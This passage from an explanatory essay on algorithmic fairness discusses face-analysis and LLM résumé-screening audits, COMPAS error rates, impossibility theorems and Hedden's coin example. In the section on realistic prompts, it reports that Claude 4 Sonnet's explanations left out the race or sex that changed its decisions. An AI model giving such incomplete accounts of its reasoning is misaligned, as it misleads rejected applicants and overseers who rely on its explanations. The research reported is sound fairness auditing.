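The software applied one formula to everybody without using race as an input, so it would count as fair even under the blind version of P. But it put healthier patients ahead of sicker ones, which defeats the purpose of the programme. It also had harmful bias under the middle definition, because the same records contained a better label. The more cautious version of P, which requires reasonable accuracy for different kinds of people, can avoid this counterexample only if "accuracy" means accuracy about illness, because the software was accurate about cost for both groups.

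### Face analysis and Amazon's recruiting tool

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify people in photographs as men or women. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, a group with a fairly even mix of sexes and skin tones. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

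Earlier test sets would have hidden most of this. In one that the US government released, only 22 of 500 people were darker-skinned women. If a program gets 34.7% of them wrong, that adds 1.5 percentage points to its overall error rate. In the new set, where they make up 21.3% of the people, the same error rate for this group adds 7.4 points. A buyer who saw only the overall error rate on the older set could easily have thought the program worked well for everyone.

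The study shows a large disparity when the same procedure is applied to everyone, but it provides less evidence about the cause. Outsiders could not inspect the companies' training photographs, and Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings, which suit lighter skin, may also have contributed. They did not follow anyone harmed by a wrong guess, and the amount of harm depends on what the program is used for.

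The 2018 figures are for versions no longer on sale. In a 2019 follow-up audit, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions and that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM, whose program had the 34.7% error rate, stopped selling general-purpose face analysis in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classification feature. The quick improvement suggests that so large a gap was never necessary for the programs to work.

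The evidence is much thinner for Amazon's recruiting tool, a well-known case. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had scrapped the secret project because the tool showed bias against women. It had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". This fits the idea that a model can turn past hiring patterns into a rule. But outside researchers never tested the tool, and Amazon said that its recruiters had not used it to evaluate candidates, so it may never have affected a hiring decision.

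### Identical résumés with different names

Employers can now use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to read job applications. Researchers test whether a candidate's identity affects the model's answers by using a method from older studies of human employers. They write one résumé, put different names on it and compare the answers.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models and about 6,000 real entry-level job adverts. For each model they compared 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a typically Black or typically white name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, said yes to white names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine of them favoured Black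 names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. The results for sex were similar, as these six models show:

| Model | Race gap (percentage points) | Sex gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5-turbo** | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | None detected | 5.80 for women |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
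| **Gemini-2.5-flash** | 0.37 for Black names | None detected |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | None detected | None detected |

The smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, given how many comparisons the study made. A two-point gap is also small for any one employer, but it matters more if many employers use the same model.

An average gap also understates how often the name matters. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the name changed the answer in 1,396 pairs. In 953 of them only the white candidate got an interview, and in 443 only the Black candidate did. If those pairs had split evenly, the average gap would have been zero, but the same number of candidates would have lost an interview because of their names.

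Gao and colleagues suggest that the direction changed because developers altered the later stages of training, which adjust how a model behaves. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and only one of the 14 models dates from before the supposed change. If they are right, old hiring data may explain the gap in GPT-3.5-turbo but not the gaps in the opposite direction.

Other audits give a less tidy picture:

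- An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had a GPT model score résumés with randomly assigned names. As Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, summarize the results, women got higher scores and Black men got lower ones. A comparison of all Black candidates with all white candidates could miss that pattern.
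- *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive gender and racial bias in résumé screening, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.
- *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies. One model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when the résumé had a name, whether male or female. An audit that only compared men with women wouldn't have noticed.

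In all these tests, the researchers used the same model and instructions for every candidate. An applicant who loses an interview because of their name has the same kind of complaint as Jamila, who lost points with a lender because of hers.

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that name-swapping experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of a person's identity are as easy to change as a name. For example, if a woman's résumé has a gap because she was raising children, an audit that changes only her name won't show how much the gap hurts her chances.

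### Does the effect survive realistic prompts?

These audits often give the model much shorter instructions than an employer would. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this matters. With simple prompts that told the model not to discriminate, they found almost no difference by race or sex. They then kept the warnings and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

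The gaps were hard to predict. With details about Meta in the prompt, three leading models of the time had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered yes or no directly. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's remarks about diversity were responsible, but deleting the remarks left the gaps about the same size.

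For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, but neither appeared in its written explanations. Rejected candidates could therefore object to the explanation as well as the decision, because even with the model's full explanation, they would not learn what had made the difference.

Removing names would not be enough either, because the models also reacted to colleges with mostly Black or mostly white students. Karvonen and Marks therefore tried a form of blindness inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers averaged the vectors for text about Black people and for text about white people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They then replaced each vector v with

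v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If Black candidates average 4 on this scale and white candidates average 2, every vector moves to 3. They did the same for sex. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

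So the effect can persist with realistic prompts, and realistic details can even produce it in a model that had looked unbiased. The experiment simplifies hiring, since most prompts had no detailed job description and the candidates were only Black or white and male or female, and developers have since released newer models. But an employer can't rely on a short test, or on an instruction not to discriminate, to show that its system ignores race and sex.

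### Salaries instead of interviews

The direction of a gap can also depend on what the model is asked. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race varied much more across models.

The male and female versions differed in description as well as in name, title and pronouns. The female version of one candidate was "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male version was "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate the effect of the description from that of the name, title and pronouns, the researchers took 300 résumés and also paired male names with the female descriptions and female names with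 the male ones. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so they used the other four models. When DeepSeek played an ordinary recruiter, the male version's advantage was 2.50%, of which the name, title and pronouns accounted for 1.47 points and the description for 1.03.

In that role, three of the four models gave higher estimates based on the male name, title and pronouns alone. Only one did when the prompt described a senior expert with fairness training. The descriptions affected every model's estimates in both roles.

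It is unclear whether the effect of the descriptions is a bias. A technical lead might reasonably expect to earn more than a people manager. But if referees tend to call a man "decisive" and a woman "empathetic" for the same work, a model that sets higher pay for "decisive" candidates passes on the referees' bias. The effect of the name is harder to defend. It also shows that a favourable result on one task doesn't guarantee a favourable result on another. In Gao and colleagues' audit, a DeepSeek model gave women more interviews, so a woman could in principle be more likely to get an interview and still get a lower offer.

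*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. When the candidate's name changed, the facts stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism varied a little, mostly in the extreme cases. In a simulated hiring round, this variation made decisions less stable without consistently harming one group. A candidate rejected because of it can complain of arbitrary treatment, but not of harmful bias, because the disadvantage isn't systematic.

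### Changing the data and the process separately

An audit of a finished product shows the combined effect of its data and how it uses them. In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built models that let them vary the two separately. To control the process, they used a version of their earlier measure, which compares a model's reasons for its decisions about similar people from two groups. During training, they penalized differences in these reasons to make the process fairer, or rewarded them to make it unfair. They then measured the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions.

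The results are clearest for a synthetic dataset of 20,000 people, because the researchers knew exactly how they had made it:

| | Similar reasons for both groups | Different reasons for each group |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups equally likely to have the positive label** | 1.2 points | 12.4 points |
| **About 65% of one group and 35% of the other have it** | 22.2 points | 34.2 points |

A model whose process was fair by this measure still produced a gap of 22.2 points when the data were unequal. The researchers created their "biased" dataset by giving one group the positive label more often, but nothing in the set-up makes any of those labels wrong. A model that predicted every label perfectly would have a gap of about 30 points. The experiment shows that a disparity in the data can pass through a consistent process. Like the court's arrest records, it can't show whether the groups really differed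 or someone had recorded their outcomes unfairly.

Wang and colleagues conclude that an unfair process influences outcomes more than biased data does. That was true for most of their datasets, but in this one, unequal labels alone produced a larger gap than an unfair process alone. The comparison also depends on how much of each kind of bias the researchers chose to add, so it is weak evidence about which is the bigger problem in practice.

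Their more useful finding is that a preference in a model's formula can offset an inequality in its data. They trained models on data that favoured one group and then adjusted the weight on group membership by hand. When the weight favoured the same group, the gap in outcomes grew, but when it favoured the other group, the gap shrank at first and then grew again as the weight increased. A model can therefore produce equal outcomes when both the preference and the inequality are present, and someone who checked only the outcomes would not know about either.

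Making the process fairer usually narrowed the gap in outcomes. Across seven datasets, the average gap fell from 19.1 to 12.2 points, and accuracy fell by about one point. For the COMPAS court data, however, the gap rose slightly, from 23.9 to 26.1 points. The reasons behind the original model's decisions did not clearly favor either racial group, so there was little in the process to correct.

### The same decision for different reasons

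Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, studied the reverse case, where a credit model's results look fair but the reasons for them differ between groups. They matched each applicant with someone from the other group who had the same actual outcome and similar finances, and estimated how much each feature contributed to each person's score. They used the term "hidden bias" for cases where both people got the same prediction for clearly different reasons.

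In mortgage records from 2024, an ordinary model showed hidden bias for about half of the applicants, even though its error rates for white and non-white applicants differed by only 0.6 percentage points. When researchers also trained a model to give consistent reasons, that share fell to about 1%, and the difference in error rates was still less than one percentage point.

In a German credit dataset, three methods meant to make outcomes fairer left hidden bias affecting about 90% of applicants. This result is more dramatic but less convincing, because the models' error rates also differed between men and women by 18 to 34 percentage points, so an ordinary outcome test would have found a problem anyway.

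Popoola and Sheppard also suggest that consistent reasoning naturally leads to fairer outcomes. In one test on the German data, they trained a model only to predict well and reason consistently, and the gap in error rates fell to zero. But the model may simply have approved every applicant, which would also give a gap of zero. About 70% of the people in this dataset are good credit risks, so a model that approved everyone would have an F1 score, a common measure of how well a model classifies, of 2 × 0.7 × 1/(0.7 + 1) = 0.8235. The paper reports exactly this score for its model.

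The paper accepts that its measure of hidden bias can also show some difference when a model treats the groups identically. Two people with similar finances may differ in other ways, such as their jobs or where they live, so the reasons for the model's decisions about them can differ too. The mortgage result is good evidence that equal error rates don't guarantee similar reasons, but it doesn't show that half of the applicants suffered discrimination. An applicant who was approved either way may not have suffered any harm.

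### Which findings count against P?

If the study of the health software is right, that case is enough to refute P. It is also the only one of these cases in which researchers traced harm to real people to a flaw in the data. Reports about Amazon's tool suggest the same kind of flaw, but they include no test of the tool and no known victim.

The face analysis study and the experiment with synthetic data show disparities but don't establish that biased data harmed anyone. The résumé audits show that a name can change a decision. This counts against P as first stated, but not against the cautious version, which requires relevant inputs. The audits don't show which part of the training made the name matter. A developer could investigate this by changing one stage of training at a time and running the same résumés through each version. To learn how much harm results, researchers would also need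 to track real applicants at employers that use these models.

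## Do unequal error rates show that a system is unfair?

Many audits report only a gap between groups, often in error rates. If fairness required equal error rates, an auditor who found unequal rates would have proved the system unfair. People have argued about this requirement since 2016, when ProPublica published its findings about COMPAS.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of committing another crime. According to Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, it uses up to 137 facts about a person, which come from criminal records and from the defendant's own answers. Race is not one of them. ProPublica's reporters compared scores from Broward County with later arrest records and counted a score of 5 or more as high risk. They concluded,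 in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that the tool made mistakes about Black and white defendants "at roughly the same rate but in very different ways". Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, gives the figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Rated high risk, among those who did not reoffend** | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| **Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend** | 28.0% | 47.7% |

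The top row gives the false positive rates. Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) defines this rate as the percentage of actually negative people whom a system falsely predicts to be positive. "Positive" means having the predicted outcome, which here is reoffending, recorded as being arrested again. The bottom row gives the false negative rates, the share of positive people whom the system predicts to be negative. Black defendants fared worse on both rates.

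Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, accepted these figures but replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this property predictive parity. In her sample of 6,150 defendants from the same county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. These rates and the error rates above imply that, among defendants rated high risk, about 63% of Black defendants and about 59% of white defendants reoffended. Other researchers defended COMPAS because it was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended about equally often.

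ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same mistakes by different totals. ProPublica measured the defendants whom COMPAS had wrongly rated high risk as a share of everyone who did not reoffend, while Northpointe measured them as a share of everyone rated high risk.

Each comparison has some moral appeal. Imagine a Black defendant and a white defendant who will both stay out of trouble if released. It seems unfair if one of them is more likely to get a high rating, because people in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. But the judge has to act before anybody knows who will reoffend. If the same rating meant a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for the other, the judge would have a reason to treat people with identical ratings differently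 because of their race.

Unequal error rates can lead directly to unequal sentences. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a court gives everyone rated high risk a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of the two groups then differ by the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. COMPAS's false positive rates were 0.449 for Black defendants and 0.235 for white defendants. If the extra time were twelve months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not (12 × (0.449 − 0.235)).

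### Why one tool can't pass both tests

An obvious compromise would be to demand a tool with equal error rates and predictive parity. Chouldechova showed why this is not possible when groups reoffend at different rates, unless the tool never wrongly rates anyone high risk. Four quantities are linked by an equation that holds in any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, or positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. The last factor, 1 − FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk. The middle factor is the number of false alarms for each correct high rating, which is two-thirds if PPV is 0.6. The first factor is needed because FPR is a share of the people who don't reoffend, who make up less of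 the group when the base rate is higher.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 3,000 people, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 900 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (70%) | 1,050 | 630 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 1,750 | 1,050 |
| People wrongly rated high risk | 700 | 420 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,500 | 2,100 |
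| **False positive rate** | **0.47** | **0.20** |

The court could equalize the false positive rates by ignoring four in every seven high ratings in Group 1, chosen at random. That would reduce Group 1's rate to 0.20, but the tool would then identify only 30% of reoffenders in Group 1, compared with 70% in Group 2. Or the court could wrongly rate another 560 people in Group 2 as high risk, which would harm them without helping anyone in Group 1. Both false positive rates would then be 0.47, but a high rating would be correct 60% of the time in Group 1 and only 39% in Group 2.

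Choosing a different cut-off doesn't solve the problem either. Chouldechova also found large gaps in error rates at the higher cut-off that some critics preferred because they thought ProPublica's definition of high risk was too broad.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in each group for people in the positive class, and the same average score in each group for people in the negative class. They showed that a tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

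In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, p. Let u be the average score of people who reoffend and v the average score of people who don't. Then p = pu + (1 − p)v, which rearranges to v = (1 − u) × p/(1 − p). If two groups have the same u and v but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only if u = 1 and v = 0, which means that every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

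Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even a tool that only comes close to meeting all three conditions must also come close to perfect prediction or be working with nearly equal base rates. The result applies to any method of producing scores, including a judge's estimates. Researchers have since found further conflicts. *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023) describes realistic circumstances in which a tool that satisfies a third kind of measure, counterfactual fairness, must violate both predictive parity and equal error rates.

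If fairness required every one of these measures, almost no imperfect system could be fair to groups with different base rates. Some scholars accept a similar conclusion, including the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, whom Hedden quotes as inferring that "race neutrality is not attainable". Others think the theorems concern only the measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Green and Hu's objection that treating incompatible statistics as proof that fairness is impossible is "mistaking the map for the territory". The theorems can't settle this disagreement, because they prove only that the measures conflict. Anyone who thinks fairness is still possible has to explain which measures it doesn't require, and why.

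### What a false positive rate leaves out

Statistical parity, which requires a system to give the same share of each group a positive prediction, is easy to give up as a measure of fairness. As Hedden notes, a predictor that was right about everybody would violate it whenever base rates differed between groups, and it is hard to see why that alone would make the predictor unfair.

Equal false positive rates are harder to dismiss, because a perfect predictor would have them. But the rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose police start bringing another 1,500 people from Group 1 to court for trivial offences. All get low ratings and none reoffends. The false positive rate for Group 1 falls from 47% (700 of 1,500) to 23% (700 of 3,000), which is close to Group 2's. Yet the tool has not changed and the same 700 people are wrongly rated high risk, so the rate has fallen only because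 the police have treated Group 1 worse.

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Robert Long questions whether equal false positive rates measure fairness. According to *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024), Long accepts that a person whom a tool wrongly rates high risk can complain of the error, but he denies that a higher false positive rate for their group shows that they faced a higher risk of error because of their group.

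### Hedden's coins and rooms

Hedden looked for a predictor that everyone would agree was fair, then checked which fairness measures it violated. In the example, each person receives a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then enters one of two rooms at random. The predictor uses the number on each person's label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

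In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply. Then 9 + 1 = 10 people in room A get heads, as do 6 + 4 = 10 people in room B, so the base rate is 0.5 in both rooms. The predictor still fails ten of the eleven measures that Hedden collected from the literature:

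| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 7/8 | 3/5 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
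| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Heads predictions divided by actual heads | 12/10 | 10/10 |

The only criterion it satisfies is calibration within groups. For example, three-quarters of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and the same would be true in the other room if anyone there had that score.

The gaps arise because the coins in room A have chances of heads far from 0.5, so their results are easier to predict than those in room B, where the coins are all close to even. A person's room doesn't affect their score, and no other method would predict better from the labels. Hedden concludes that none of the ten measures can be necessary for fairness. The example also shows that unequal base rates aren't the only cause of such gaps, since the base rates here are the same.

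Hedden adds payoffs to answer the objection that nothing is at stake in guessing how a coin will land. Suppose everyone who gets tails after a heads prediction has to pay $10. Then 40% of the people who get tails in room B must pay, but only 30% of those in room A. People in room B might feel unlucky, but a person whose coin has a 0.6 chance of heads would have faced the same risk in room A.

Hedden doesn't claim that the rooms resemble racial groups, which have histories of oppression and influence what happens to their members. He also asks only whether a predictor is unfair to individuals because of their group, and he accepts that people may use a fair predictor unfairly. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what fairness always requires.

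### Are people too unlike coins?

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a reply to Hedden that she wrote with three colleagues. They accept that Hedden's argument is correct but think it doesn't cover machine learning systems, which predict what one person will do from records of other people. We can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing that coin a thousand times, but machine learning can't do this with a defendant or a borrower. Equal error rates might still be necessary for these systems to be fair.

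Fleisher responds with a modified example in which a factory makes coins in batches, every coin in a batch has the same chance of heads, and the labels come from tosses of other coins in the same batch. The predictor now relies on data about other people's coins, but its error rates are unchanged and it seems just as fair as before. Fleisher adds that a society might use the result to hand out something scarce that it had decided to distribute by lottery.

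Real people who share a set of features don't all have the same chance of repaying a loan or committing a crime. If half the coins in a batch had a 0.9 chance of heads and half had a 0.3 chance, all of them would get the label 0.6, and a person with a 0.3 coin could object to a prediction of heads. That objection is reasonable, much like Ines's complaint that the bank grouped her with people who had lost their jobs. But it would be equally reasonable if the two rooms had identical false positive rates, because the person is objecting to being judged by the batch's average instead of their own coin's chance.

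Fleisher also discusses a case about people instead of coins, from the philosopher Clinton Castro. A court has a limited number of vouchers for free anger management counselling and gives them to defendants whom a calibrated tool rates as being at high risk of violence. Men are more often violent, and the tool has a higher false positive rate for men. Men who would not have been violent are therefore more likely to get free counselling than women who would not have been, which hardly seems unfair to the men.

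A defender of equal error rates could reply that only harmful errors need to be equal. That is more plausible, but it means that nobody can decide which rates matter without knowing how the court uses the predictions. This reply also doesn't deal with Castro's second case, in which the court lowers the bar for rating women high risk until their false positive rate matches men's. If a high rating leads to detention, the court detains some women only to make the rates equal.

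### Grant's version of equal error rates

The philosopher David Grant defends equalized odds, the requirement that groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, by changing what counts as an error. On Hedden's definition, predicting heads for a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads is a mistake if the coin lands tails. Grant thinks we should ask whether the person was qualified when the decision was made, and being qualified sometimes means having a certain tendency. If the relevant tendency is to land heads more often than not, this coin has it even if it lands tails. The predictor was then right about everyone in both rooms, so the error rates were equal at zero.

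This version fits the bank's mistake about farmers well. Suppose an applicant is qualified if their chance of repaying is above 0.7. Then all 1,000 farmers the bank refused were qualified, like the 1,000 salaried applicants it lent to. Under Grant's criterion, all 1,000 refusals are errors, including those of the 100 farmers who would have defaulted, because they too had a high enough chance of repaying when they applied.

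Grant's requirement also fits a problem he calls evidentiary unfairness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. Someone from a poor neighbourhood may be very unlikely to reoffend but have no way to show it, because the available data make them look like their neighbours. An equally low-risk person from a richer neighbourhood doesn't have this difficulty. If this happens systematically, qualified people in one group are wrongly refused more often than those in another, even if every score is the best estimate the evidence allows.

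But the revised requirement is harder to test, because records show who reoffended, not how likely each person was to reoffend when the decision was made. We can't tell from ProPublica's figures whether COMPAS satisfied Grant's version of equalized odds, because ProPublica counted a low-risk person who unexpectedly reoffended in the same way as a high-risk person who did. Grant's version also normally conflicts with calibration within groups when base rates differ. If he is right that fairness requires his version, then either fairness doesn't always require calibration too, or many imperfect systems are bound to be unfair.

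### Is calibration necessary?

Hedden's example does not count against calibration, but only because the set-up makes calibration impossible to violate. He argues for calibration on the grounds that a score should have the same value as evidence whatever a person's group. He thinks that if a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance for men and a 60% chance for women, people are being treated differently because of their sex.

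Hu replies that calibration doesn't guarantee what a score means for any particular person, because everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, a woman called Emily has a score of 8, which is meant to indicate an 80% chance of some outcome. The tool is calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex. Among people with a score of 8, the outcome occurs at these rates:

| Group to which Emily belongs | Share with the outcome |
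|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

Philosophers of probability have no agreed way to determine Emily's own chance, a difficulty they call the reference class problem. Calibration by race doesn't show that her score of 8 means the same as a Black man's 8, since that would assume that race is the right group to use for both of them. Calibration for every possible group would avoid the problem, but only a perfect predictor can achieve it, because if a tool makes any mistakes, we can define a group that consists of the people it got wrong.

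Hu's argument weakens the usual reason for thinking calibration necessary, but it does not rule out other reasons. Failures of calibration can still cause harm. In her example, women with a score of 8 have the outcome much less often than the score implies, so a court that detained them because of that score would overestimate the risk they pose. Hu does show that a particular defendant doesn't learn much from the fact that a score passed a calibration test for one or two groups. The bank's model could have passed such a test for men and women and still have been wrong about farmers.

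To show that calibration isn't necessary, a critic needs a fair system that lacks it. Lippert-Rasmussen offers a hiring committee that assesses 500 men and 500 women. Because past discrimination kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. The committee judges each person correctly 90% of the time, whatever their sex:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people judged qualified | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
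| Unqualified people judged qualified | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| Everyone judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Share of these who really are qualified | 84% | 27% |

The error rates are equal, but the verdict "qualified" is correct far more often for men than for women. A test using identical résumés would find no bias, because changing an applicant's sex would never change the committee's decision. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most of us would agree that the committee isn't biased against men. If so, it is odd to insist that a court's tool must be calibrated to be fair. He is less sure how to resolve the conflict, and one could instead conclude that the committee should have looked for better evidence before hiring anyone. But it would be strange to tell a qualified man that the committee had wronged him because it also judged so many unqualified women qualified, when they were no more likely to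 be judged qualified than unqualified men were.

In Fleisher's counterexample to calibration, a city must decide which houses to treat for lead paint, which Black homeowners are more likely to have. Treatment is cheap, and a missed house could poison a child, so the city gives every house the maximum score of 10 and treats them all. Black families' homes are then more likely to contain lead than white families' homes with the same score, which violates calibration, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. A defender of calibration could say that these scores aren't predictions, since the city would treat every house anyway. Calibration would then still be a requirement, but only for scores that people use as estimates of risk.

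Benjamin Eva's case, which Hu discusses, is less persuasive. An insurer scores drivers by their credit rating alone, giving everybody with good credit a score of 5% and everybody with bad credit a score of 10%. Young drivers have accidents at a rate of 3.75% whether their credit is good or bad, while the rates for old drivers are 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad credit. If the credit groups are equally large, the scores are too high by the same average amount for young and old drivers, so Eva thinks the insurer is fair to both age groups even though the scores are not calibrated. Hu points out that the scores separate young drivers by credit, which has no connection with their accidents. A young driver with bad credit gains nothing from another young driver's lower score.

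Hu thinks invented cases like these can mislead. Coins have only one relevant feature, and a two-column table can make a crude rule look like the best anyone could do. That is a good reason not to infer from the rooms that COMPAS is fair, but it doesn't undermine Hedden's narrower point, because a rule about all fair systems has to hold in simple cases too.

### Disparities as evidence

Deborah Hellman treats unequal error rates as an important sign of possible unfairness, though they don't prove it and a system can be unfair without them. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that predictive accuracy concerns what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how we should act. She therefore pays more attention to the ratio of false positives to false negatives than to predictive accuracy. Babic and Johnson King look for signs of unequal concern in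 the same ratio.

Hellman thinks an unequal ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness, but not unfairness in itself, because the ratio also depends on facts about the groups. In Hedden's rooms, for example, the predictor makes three false positives for every false negative in room A and equal numbers of each in room B. Yet it uses the same threshold of 0.5 in both rooms, so the relative weight it gives the two mistakes is the same in both.

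Fleisher extends this approach to all the usual fairness measures. Violating a measure can be evidence of unfairness, and satisfying it can be evidence of fairness, but what we know about the case can strengthen or cancel that evidence. For example, a college might use accurate predictions of who will graduate to admit white applicants, then admit the same share of Black applicants at random. The college would satisfy statistical parity, but anyone who knew how it chose applicants would see that it was unfair.

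How strongly a gap in error rates suggests unfairness depends on how large a gap we would expect from a fair system. Chouldechova's equation gives a rough estimate of this expected gap for COMPAS. If a high rating were right 62.5% of the time in both groups and the tool missed 28% of reoffenders in both, the base rates of 51% and 39% would lead to false positive rates of about 45% and 28%. The actual rates were 44.9% and 23.5%. Even a tool with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would therefore have had a 17-point gap, so most of the actual 21-point gap isn't good evidence that COMPAS treated the two groups differently. However, this calculation assumes that arrest records measure reoffending accurately in both groups, and label bias could explain part of the difference in base rates.

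The bank's refusals are much stronger evidence of unfairness. It turned away every farmer who would have repaid, but no salaried applicant who would have. The two groups had the same base rates and the same individual chances of repayment, which rules out both innocent explanations from the theorems and the coins. An investigator who saw this should look at how the model scores farmers, and would soon find the deposit gap.

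A gap in a tool's error rates may also differ from the gap in people's actual outcomes. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a loose connection with real outcomes, and that we should study systems in the organizations that use them. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Albright on judges who could depart from recommendations based on risk scores. The judges imposed cash bail against the recommendation more often on Black defendants than on white ones, a disparity that an audit of the scores alone would have missed.

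### Harmful bias without a metric

N is the claim that a fair system must be free of harmful bias. If a supporter of N defined harmful bias as a violation of any of these measures, the coin example would refute N, because its predictor is fair but violates ten of them. Defining harmful bias by only one measure would help little, since equal false positive rates are violated in the rooms example and calibration is apparently violated in the hiring case.

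N is much easier to defend on the middle definition, which covers only harmful disadvantages that the system's legitimate purpose doesn't require. The original predictor harms nobody. If we add the $10 penalty, people who get tails in room B lose money more often, but no other predictor would be as accurate, so the purpose of predicting the coins requires the difference. The predictor therefore has no harmful bias in this sense, and a supporter of N can agree with Hedden that it is fair.

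The same definition makes it harder to show from its error rates that a real system is unfair. An auditor has to show that the gap harms people and that some workable alternative would reduce it. In the example, a court wrongly rated 47% of non-reoffenders in one group as high risk, compared with 20% in the other. Suppose the court could buy a better tool at a reasonable price, one that still identified 70% of reoffenders but was right about 80% of the people it rated high risk, instead of 60%. By the equation, the false positive rates would fall to 17.5% and 7.5%, and the gap between them would shrink from 27 percentage points to 10.

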